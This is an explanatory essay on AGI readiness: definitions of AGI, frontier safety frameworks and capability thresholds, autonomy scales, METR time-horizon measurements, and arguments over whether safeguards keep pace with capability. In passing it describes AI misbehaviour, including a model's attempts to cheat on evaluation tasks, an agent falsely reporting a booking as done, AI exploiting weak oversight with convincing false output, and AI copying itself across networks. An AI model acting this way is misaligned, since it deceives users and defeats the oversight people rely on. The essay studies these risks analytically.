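# Readiness for AGI: whether preparedness standards set in advance can hold as AI systems grow more capable

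## What readiness for AGI means and where the demand for it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most of the work people do with their minds, unlike older software that did one thing, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Several companies have said they intend to build it. Readiness for AGI means having the knowledge, safeguards and institutions to develop, deploy and govern such a system safely when it arrives. Much of the debate concerns rules that AI companies have written for themselves since 2023, in which they name the dangerous abilities they will test for in new models and the protections they will put in place if they find those abilities.

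### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud seems to have been the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, according to *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), a survey of expert opinion. He used it for machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation.

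The best-known definition today comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) use a less demanding definition in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report for RAND Europe. Under theirs, AI only has to match or exceed humans at most economically useful *cognitive* work, while OpenAI's wording, as they point out, arguably includes most physical labour as well. A system that could do the job of nearly every lawyer, programmer and accountant, but could not fit a pipe or lift a patient, might therefore count as AGI under RAND Europe's definition but not under OpenAI's.

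*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, defines AGI without reference to the economy, as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. In 2023, researchers at the same laboratory had proposed replacing the single threshold with five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", according to *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR also lists definitions based on economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or worldwide economic growth of 10 per cent a year. Those results are easy to measure, but profit also depends on prices and competitors, so it is a poor guide to what an AI system can do.

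Negele and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by the work the AI has to master. Some definitions require AI that does AI research as well as human experts do. Others require mastery of all the desk-bound parts of science, of all cognitive work in the economy, or of all work, including physical work. Negele and colleagues treat these as stages that AI could plausibly reach in that order. They also guess that AI that does Nobel-level science may be easier to build than AI that reliably handles ordinary office work, because science may be easier to train on.

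The cognitive definition seems the most useful for questions of safety, because a system doesn't need a body to break into a computer network or explain to someone how to grow a pathogen.

### Why readiness does not depend on the definition

The choice of AGI definition matters because different definitions may be met years apart. Toner explains in *The term AGI is almost useless* that AI systems have jagged abilities, so a model can be far ahead of most people at one task and behind them at a neighbouring one. Serious people have variously claimed that AGI arrived in April 2025, December 2025 or February 2026, while others say it is still a decade or more away.

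When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interpreted this as a claim about history, like saying that the smartphone era has begun, and pointed out that OpenAI had not officially declared that it had built AGI. Mondaq's *Special Edition* reports that Brockman himself called the term a "gray, fuzzy thing". Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI was already here. If a company had promised in 2023 to take some precaution "when AGI arrives", it would be hard to say whether the promise fell due that week.

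*AGI is not a milestone* makes a more radical version of this point. The explosion of the first atomic bomb made it obvious that the Manhattan Project had succeeded. The essay argues that AGI has no such moment, because no level of ability has special significance and a system's effects depend on how people use it. People could therefore only call a system AGI in retrospect. The essay also concludes that declaring AGI would have no implications for safety, since new technology spreads through society at a human pace. That conclusion does not follow from the vagueness of the word. A particular ability can be dangerous on the day a company releases it, whatever people call the system.

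The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections around new models because their tests before release could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Each company had to decide whether it was ready for one specific thing its model might be able to do, and it could do that without deciding whether the model was AGI.

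So readiness for AGI requires different preparations at different times. The last may be needed when AI can do most cognitive work, but several are needed earlier, and at least one is needed already.

### "Not ready", and "on track to be ready"

Miles Brundage, who gave the demand for AGI readiness its most quoted form, spent six years at OpenAI, first as a research scientist on its policy team, then as head of policy research, and finally as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. His team worked on both OpenAI's own capacity to handle increasingly powerful AI and the world's, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. The article *End of an Era* gives his rough definition of being ready for AGI as "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems".

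Brundage's definition sets no fixed point at which readiness is complete. It refers to "increasingly capable" systems, so being ready for this year's systems doesn't guarantee being ready for next year's. The definition also covers developing, deploying and governing AI. A laboratory can do the first two, but governing takes legislators, regulators and courts, so no company can be ready alone in this sense, however careful it is.

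In October 2024 Brundage resigned and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that "the world is also not ready". He added that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready at the relevant time, a qualification that arguably matters more than the verdict itself.

The first question is about the present, and in 2024 the answer could be "no" without cause for panic, since by most definitions AGI did not yet exist. The second is whether the preparations, continuing at their present rate, will be complete before the system arrives. If the preparations in 2024 needed six more years, they would be on time for a system that arrived in 2035 but two years late for one that arrived in 2028. Neither date is known. In December 2025, Negele and colleagues thought AGI could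 plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and stressed how uncertain this was. With a range that wide, the preparations could be either on time or late.

Under this framing, if preparations are off track, one can either prepare faster or delay the system. AI companies influence both when preparations are finished and when the system arrives, which is why discussions of readiness often include promises to stop or wait alongside promises to do more safety research.

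Brundage thought the remaining gaps were substantial enough to occupy him for the rest of his career, though he did not claim that the world was off track. Griffin (2024) reports in *The world is not ready for the next huge development in AI* that Brundage thought readiness in time would depend on regulation and on how the culture around AI safety changed.

OpenAI wound down the AGI Readiness team as he left. According to his farewell message, which *End of an Era* reprints, the economists, until recently a sub-team, moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, the other members joined various teams, and a new "mission alignment" group took over some projects. It was the second such closure that year. In May OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, a year after announcing it with a pledge of 20 per cent of the company's computing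 power over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led that team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

It is unclear how much to read into this. *End of an Era* takes the departure as a sign that the old OpenAI was dead, and raises the possibility that the company's plans to become a for-profit business contributed to it. Brundage's own reasons were milder. He wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and he felt he had done much of what he came to do. OpenAI offered to support his later work, and he went on to found AVERI, an institute for the verification and evaluation of AI. Moving people to other teams also does not show that their work stopped. The episode does show that the group responsible for asking whether OpenAI was ready existed at OpenAI's discretion, and that after October 2024 the company no longer had an AGI Readiness team.

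Also, nobody can check whether a company is "on track" unless somebody has written down what readiness would consist of.

### From a worry to written standards

People had tried to write it down before Brundage spoke. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

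This standard was set in advance, and it depends on what "AGI" means. Deciding whether the promise applies requires defining AGI, forecasting a rival's progress two years ahead, and judging the rival's values. No test can settle all three, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

Around 2023, attention shifted to things that could be tested. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that more powerful models would need new alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as people intend) and tests to show when current techniques were failing. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* notes that by May 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was drafting a standard, aimed at the leading companies, for testing models for dangerous abilities.

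Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed, among other things, to publishing a framework of this kind. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. More than half of the frameworks dated from 2025.

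OpenAI's framework was ten months old when Brundage said that OpenAI was not ready. A company can have a standard that correctly states what it would need to be ready and still lack those things.

Vaguer promises also exist alongside the frameworks. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), expects periods when the company must work with governments and other developers to make sure that they have "sufficiently solved" serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He does not define AGI, and he gives no measure of "sufficiently", whereas the frameworks try to supply one.

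### The vocabulary of the frameworks

A *preparedness standard* is a rule, written before a system exists, that sets out what a company must have in place before it develops that system further, uses it or releases it. A *frontier safety framework* is the document in which a developer publishes its preparedness standards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Bengio and colleagues find that these documents deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that acts autonomously. Many of the measures are voluntary.

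The central device is the *capability threshold*, a specified level of ability at which the framework requires stronger protection. A simple example is "The model can give a beginner real help in making a biological weapon." A *capability evaluation* is a test meant to show whether a model has reached the threshold. Testers might ask it questions that only an experienced virologist could answer. They have to try hard to draw out its full ability, since a half-hearted test would make a dangerous model look safe. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, limiting who may use it, monitoring what they do with it, and protecting the model itself from theft.

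In principle, a company sets a capability threshold and the matching safeguards in advance, tests each new model, and adds the safeguards if the model crosses the threshold. In 2025, three developers added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that their models could help make a biological weapon, though they had not shown that the models could. In practice, the rule had changed from "if the model can do X" to "if we cannot rule out that the model can do X", which is safer but much easier to trigger.

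*Internal deployment* is a company's use of its own model before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. Staff may use the model to write code or run experiments for months before a launch. In his farewell message, Brundage asked his colleagues to make rigorous decisions about deployment, and said that internal deployment in particular would "become increasingly important over time". If he was right, standards may need to apply before a model is released to the public.

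These documents all rest on the argument that the more capable an AI system is, the more important it is to be ready before anyone introduces it. The question is whether standards written in advance keep their meaning once the systems act with more autonomy and affect the world more.

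## Capability, autonomy and impact as three separate quantities

Most thresholds in frontier safety frameworks describe capability. Autonomy and impact are separate quantities, but people tend to conflate the three because they have all risen together in recent years.

*Capability* is what a system can do, and how well, when competent people try to get the best out of it. A model keeps its capability even when nobody is using it. *Autonomy* is how long and how widely a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. *Impact* is how much of the world a system's actions can change, for good or bad, given its users, permissions and connections. Because impact measures potential change, a bank's payment agent has a large impact in this sense even in a week when it makes no payments.

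Capability, autonomy and impact can each grow while the other two stay the same. If a developer trains a better version of a model and leaves it on a test server, only capability grows. If a programmer who has been approving every command an AI assistant runs lets it run them without asking, its autonomy grows, although it is no more capable than before and works on the same files. If a hospital expands access to a question-answering tool from 50 nurses to 4,000, the tool's impact grows, although it still answers one question and waits for the next. A test of the model's abilities would detect only the first of these changes.

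Capability, autonomy and impact influence each other. As a system gets better, people supervise it less and give it more to do, so its autonomy and impact tend to rise too. But somebody has to decide to loosen supervision or grant more access, and they may do so long before or long after the system is good enough.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers graded autonomy long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. (An *agent* is an AI model with software tools that let it take actions, such as opening web pages or running code.) The levels of driving automation are a later example that has shaped regulation.

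Morris and colleagues (2023) set out Google DeepMind's scheme, the best known for general AI, in *Levels of AGI*. Its five capability levels compare a system with skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of them, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The scheme classes the breadth of a system's abilities only as "narrow" or "general", as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also divide breadth into five levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

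Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale of six levels. At level 0 a person does everything. At levels 1 to 4 the AI serves in turn as a tool, a consultant that a person calls on, an equal collaborator, and an expert that leads the work while a person gives guidance. At level 5 it is an agent that works entirely by itself. Better capabilities "unlock" higher levels of autonomy but don't determine which level is used. For example, even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people learning to drive will still need a car they control. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, rates the scheme highly for being explicit that a capability rating doesn't require autonomy.

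Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, go further and treat autonomy as the developer's decision. They grade it in five levels, by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that autonomy can change while capability stays the same, they follow one agent with one set of tools through all five levels on the same request, a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 1 the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3 the agent writes the plan and asks the user which literature to pursue. At level 4 it stops only when it needs something like a password or a signature. At level 5 the user can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

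The two scales use some of the same words for different things. "Consultant" is level 2 for Morris and colleagues, where the AI is the consultant, and level 3 for Feng and colleagues, where the user is. A more serious difference is that Morris and colleagues assume an agent at the top level, level 5, behaves as people intend and asks for help when it should, while Feng and colleagues don't assume this. Their version seems better for questions of safety, since an unsupervised system that behaves badly should still score high on autonomy.

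There are also specialised scales, such as the one in *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), which has five levels based on how people and AI divide authority over the work. But a scale of autonomy is a poor guide to impact. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may run in the background all year without supervision, which makes it highly autonomous, and still be able to do almost nothing. It lacks what they call "agency", the capacity to carry out intentions, which depends on its tools. Agency is close to impact, but impact also depends on how many people use the agent and on what its tools affect, since a single command may send an email or open a valve.

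### Three awkward cases

Suppose an accounting agent reads a company's invoices overnight and lists the suspicious ones. It handles 2,000 a month and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, so 20 times a month somebody in accounts wastes ten minutes. The company then gives the agent permission to pay the invoices, without changing the model or the amount of supervision. It still gets 20 a month wrong, but if the average invoice is for $5,000, as much as $100,000 a month may be paid in error.

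An agent with read-only access can still cause harm. If it can read all of a company's email, it can find passwords there, and managers act on what it reports. The company could also give the agent payment rights while reducing its autonomy, by requiring a person to sign off on anything above $1,000. This helps as long as that person reads the invoice. Feng and colleagues worry that users will approve actions without checking them, and that an agent with aims of its own could exploit this to get riskier actions approved.

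A weak language model in charge of a dam's floodgates could flood a town, even though it would be far below any frontier capability threshold. The danger is that the model is bad at its job, so a more capable model would be safer. Morris and colleagues similarly say that "Expert" systems would probably reduce the risk of botched tasks that comes with weaker systems. It seems right to leave floodgates to the people who regulate dams rather than cover them in a framework for frontier models, but safety then depends on people whom the AI developer's framework doesn't bind.

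A very capable model stored on a disk in a locked room, connected to nothing, has no autonomy and almost no impact. It could still become dangerous quickly, because the months of training are already done and connecting it might take only an afternoon. A thief could also copy the file. Even a single chemist typing in questions and reading the answers counts as a connection, and that may be enough for some kinds of harm.

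Capability is perhaps best defined as the impact a model could have if someone gave it access. Morris and colleagues similarly define AGI by what a system could do rather than what anyone has deployed it to do. The best argument for basing standards on capability is that permissions can change overnight, and a company that starts preparing only when they change will be too late.

### How far each has moved

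Nobody has a complete measure of capability. Morris and colleagues proposed no test for their levels, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their work, finds that existing tests miss much of human cognition. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On OpenAI's internal version of this index, the leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Epoch AI's estimate, counting from late 2024, is 14 points a year.

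METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, found signs of a sharper acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check much of the analysis.

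The usual measure of autonomy is METR's *time horizon*. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate how the model's chance of success varies with the time a task takes experts. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. METR would expect a model with a two-hour horizon to succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

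On this measure, GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in roughly three years.

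Estimates of the doubling time depend on the starting date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, a forum post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months.

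The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The measurements have other limits. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI are much shorter and grow more slowly.

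METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in November 2026. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that models kept improving on work where a computer can check the answer, but did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

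The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, in hours of human work, rather than autonomy as defined above. METR says it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The horizon therefore indicates how much work someone could give an agent without supervision and have an even chance of it being completed. Fewer figures exist for how much work people actually hand over. According to iXBT, agents at OpenAI went from doing half an eight-hour day of work per researcher per day to doing 5.7 such days. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. These are the company's own numbers, but a person running four agents can hardly be approving every step.

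The reach of AI has grown too. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 per cent. Most of these people presumably ask questions and read answers, so the systems have a large impact because of their number of users, despite having little autonomy.

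AI also affects the world through its use in the laboratories that develop it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing some of the code that serves models to users. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day.

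All of this is self-reported. The percentages are success rates on the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and they don't measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI now does. OpenAI also warns that the mix of tasks may have changed over the period.

Anthropic is a good example of AI's impact outpacing its autonomy. Infobae reports that METR attributed around 80 per cent of the company's acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Yet Anthropic's staff told METR that they used the models mostly as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions were still a smaller part of the work. If both are right, AI has greatly sped up research at a leading laboratory while people still direct most of what the AI does.

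### What a threshold on capability alone can miss

A rough sum shows the size of the gap. Suppose an agent takes *n* actions a day, nobody checks a share *u* of them in time, each action has a chance *p* of going badly wrong, and each such mistake costs *d*. If the checks catch every mistake they cover, which is generous, then:

expected loss per day = *n* × *u* × *p* × *d*

If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 5 per cent of them unchecked, with a one in 10,000 chance of a bad mistake and a cost of $2,000 per mistake, the expected loss is $100 a day. Suppose the company then stops checking, so that *u* rises from 5 to 100 per cent, and raises the agent's spending limit, so that a bad mistake costs $50,000. The expected loss becomes $50,000 a day, 500 times as much. A capability evaluation would give the same result in both cases, because the model hasn't changed. These averages also hide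 the fact that thousands of copies of one model may make the same mistake on the same day.

A model can therefore stay below a capability threshold while the risk from using it rises a great deal. Capability thresholds are still useful when the danger comes mostly from what the model can do. Help with a biological weapon is an example, since giving the model access to company funds would change that risk little. The gap between capability and risk matters most for harm that a system causes through its own actions.

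Thresholds that mention autonomy may not separate it from capability. Feng and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks used a model's ability to complete certain long tasks by itself as a threshold, which makes autonomy one more capability to test for. They object that a pass-or-fail result can mislead. Suppose one agent can earn money on its own, and another fails unless a person clicks "approve" once. Only the first would count as dangerous under the test, but in practice the risks are about the same because the click is easy to get.

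Their alternative is an *autonomy certificate*, which an outside body would issue after testing an agent. It would state the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and working environment. If the developer gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment, the certificate would lapse until the outside body had reviewed the agent again. The accounting agent's certificate, for example, would lapse as soon as the agent was given the ability to make payments.

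It would also be a lot of work. Companies change what their agents can reach all the time, and the developer of the underlying model may never hear about it. Feng and colleagues propose a faster review for minor changes, but someone would have to judge which changes are minor, and giving an agent permission to pay invoices may look like a routine settings change to an outsider.

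## The argument that greater capability raises the stakes of readiness

New permissions can make an unchanged model more dangerous, but the argument for readiness is mostly about what changes when the model itself improves. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, make it in a short paper by 25 researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make it at greater length, and apply it to new weapons and concentrations of power as well as to the safety of the AI itself. In outline, it has four premises and a conclusion:

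1. The more capable an AI system is, the worse the worst thing that could happen through its use or its own actions.
2. The more capable it is, the harder it is for people to notice its errors and undo them.
3. Safeguards do not improve by themselves as fast as capability does.
4. Readiness takes time to build, and the warning before a system arrives may be shorter than that.
5. Therefore readiness must be in place before anyone introduces the system, and more depends on it the more capable the system is.

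People who reject the conclusion usually reject only one or two premises. Before turning to their objections, we consider how much the argument would require if it were right.

### How much better the safeguards would have to be

A simple model shows what premise 1 implies for safeguards. It is only an illustration, and none of the figures are estimates.

expected loss = chance of a serious attempt or failure × severity × share not stopped

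Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone seriously tries to misuse a system or that the system fails badly by itself. If such an event would cause $1 billion in damage unless stopped, and safeguards stop 80 per cent of them, the expected loss is 5% × $1 billion × 20%, or $10 million a year.

The developer then replaces the model with a more capable one. The damage rises tenfold, to $10 billion, and the chance doubles to 10 per cent because more people find the model worth misusing. With the same safeguards, the expected loss is now $200 million a year. To get it back to $10 million, the developer has to stop 99 per cent of events instead of 80 per cent.

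Raising the share of attempts that safeguards stop from 80 to 99 per cent cuts failures to one twentieth. Cutting them by the same factor again would require 99.95 per cent. Higher rates are also much harder to demonstrate. A safeguard that stops only 80 per cent of attempts has less than a 5 per cent chance of stopping 14 in a row, so 14 successes in 14 realistic trials would be fairly good evidence that it does better than that. For equally strong evidence that a safeguard exceeds 99 per cent, testers would need 299 successes in a row, and for 99.95 per cent about 6,000.

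The model leaves a lot out. It treats its factors as independent, but attackers who learn that a safeguard is weak will probably try more often. Keeping the expected loss constant may also be too lenient. The second case has a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing $10 billion, and people might reasonably object to that more than to many small accidents with the same average cost.

### How much warning there would be

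Another illustrative model concerns time. If capability doubles at a steady rate, then:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ first warning level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the level at which a developer starts to prepare and the level at which the system becomes dangerous. Suppose systems become dangerous when they can do tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the developer starts work on a safeguard when a model can do 10-hour tasks. The ratio is 4, so two doublings remain. The developer has 14 months if the doubling time is seven months, METR's original estimate for its time horizons, and eight months if the doubling time is four months, which is closer to recent estimates.

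If the safeguard takes 12 months to build, a developer doing the same work in both cases finishes two months early in the first and four months late in the second.

One remedy is to start sooner. If the length of tasks models can do doubles every four months, it doubles three times in 12 months, so the developer would have to start when models could do five-hour tasks, an eighth of the threshold. But a lower warning level will cause more false alarms.

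The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that work starts on the day of the warning and that progress is smooth. But developers release new models every few months, and a single release might pass both the warning level and the threshold.

### Capability and power

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, since a more capable system can generally do whatever a weaker one can, and more. It can be true even if weak systems, like the language model in charge of a dam's floodgates, cause more accidents. The more interesting claim is that actual harm also tends to grow with capability. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues write that "more capable AI systems have larger impacts", and they expect deployment to increase massively as AI becomes better and cheaper than human workers.

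The best-known opponents of this view are Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained within people's control. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. Many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a trading program can't trade without an account, however capable it is.

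Patel (2026) makes a similar point in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, joking that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But Stalin's power came mostly from the state he ran.

This seems a good reason to doubt that a sufficiently clever system would automatically achieve its goals, but a weaker reason to doubt premise 1. People have to build limits outside the system, such as spending caps and approval steps, and then keep them in place under commercial pressure. If a very capable system is safe because of these limits, they are part of readiness.

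Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept much of this. They wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and two other forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both sides agree that nobody should give AI systems enough power to cause a catastrophe if they turn out not to behave as people intend, and that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems.

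The disagreement is then partly about whether people will keep the limits in place. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues worry that companies, governments and militaries will hand over control to AI because rivals who do so are faster and cheaper. Checking an AI's decisions takes expensive human time, and a company that keeps doing it may lose customers to one that doesn't. If people drop the limits under this pressure, the AI doesn't have to do anything to remove them.

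Some harm also needs very little power on the AI's part, since a chemist can act on a model's answers.

### Errors that people miss or cannot undo

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues give two reasons why errors may get harder to notice. More capable systems are better at exploiting weaknesses in oversight, for example by producing false but convincing output, and larger models are harder to interpret. Similarly, a teacher can usually spot a lab report faked by a 14-year-old, but a paper faked by a professor may get through peer review.

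However, more capable systems make fewer mistakes and can check each other's work. Errors may well become easier to find in programming, where a computer can test the answer. So premise 2 is probably false for some kinds of work.

An AI system that makes fewer mistakes on average can still make very bad ones. The joint Asterisk essay gives the example of a system asked to book a flight to Paris. It mishandles the website, books nothing, and then reports that the flight is booked. A human travel agent would hardly ever do that. If the system fails like this once in 500 bookings, its users will probably have stopped checking by the time it happens.

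Whether people can undo an AI system's error depends on what it can access as well as how capable it is. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment that a system made by mistake, but no one can withdraw a pathogen design once the system has posted it online. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues note that computer worms have long been able to spread and avoid detection, and they worry that future AI systems could copy themselves across networks in the same way.

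According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor regard an early period of "safety chaos" as normal for a new technology. Regulation caught up with American coal mining and meatpacking only after many accidents, and a lot of safety rules came about this way. But the damage from a mine explosion is limited to the mine, and legislators had decades to learn from repeated explosions. Learning from accidents is much less attractive when a single accident could be very large or when the technology changes completely between accidents.

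### Whether better models bring better defences

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes premise 3 as a "capability-control gap":

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for the AI capabilities that matter, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and interrupt AI systems. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, which can happen long before AI surpasses people at everything. The equation is only schematic, since the two quantities have no common unit.

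Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety, while investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. They wanted big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also argued that developers can't solve the main safety problems just by training bigger models. As models grow, some kinds of robustness (behaving predictably in new situations) improve, but others stay the same or get worse.

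The main objection is that more capable models also help defenders and safety researchers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains why it is hard to tell who benefits more. A model slightly better at finding security flaws may help attackers, while one better at fixing them or detecting intruders may help defenders, and the overall effect depends on how these abilities interact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise calls the balance between attack and defence uncertain and the evidence limited, so premise 3 is not a general law.

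Defence may lag at first. An AI system might find a software flaw in an afternoon, but every hospital that uses the software then has to install the fix, and some will take months. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues add that people need to know how to make powerful AI safe before they can rely on it for defence. A company that isn't sure it can trust its model gains little from having that model guard the network.

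Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, is that people can keep control of AI systems without solving alignment. They don't think this will be particularly hard or require scientific breakthroughs. In the Asterisk essay, Kokotajlo and his colleagues agree that such controls can work for weaker systems, but they expect the controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

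This may be the most important disagreement about premise 3, and studying current systems can't settle it, because the two sides mostly agree about those. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a developer that has fallen behind could catch up fairly quickly with existing techniques, but it would still have to do the work of improving its safeguards.

### Why preparation is slow

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate premise 4 with a thought experiment in which all the new ideas and technologies from 1925 to 2025 arrive in a single decade. In that decade, about 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the negotiators had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

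If everything sped up equally, the same history would just happen faster. But people can't think ten times as fast, and institutions often have fixed timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a century of normal technological change during which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They also cite the American drug regulator, which has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. This may be why, in the middle of a pandemic, a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

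"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" forecasts that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will produce a century's worth of progress in less than ten years, because total AI cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. That forecast may be wrong, but Premise 4 is much more modest and requires only that some important preparations take longer than the warning time available.

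MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could leave some of the preparations to advanced AI itself, but not all of them. Some dangers will come before any AI is both capable and trustworthy enough to deal with them, and some solutions work only if people start early. For example, an agreement to share power after AGI has to be made early, presumably because whoever already has the power would have little reason to sign.

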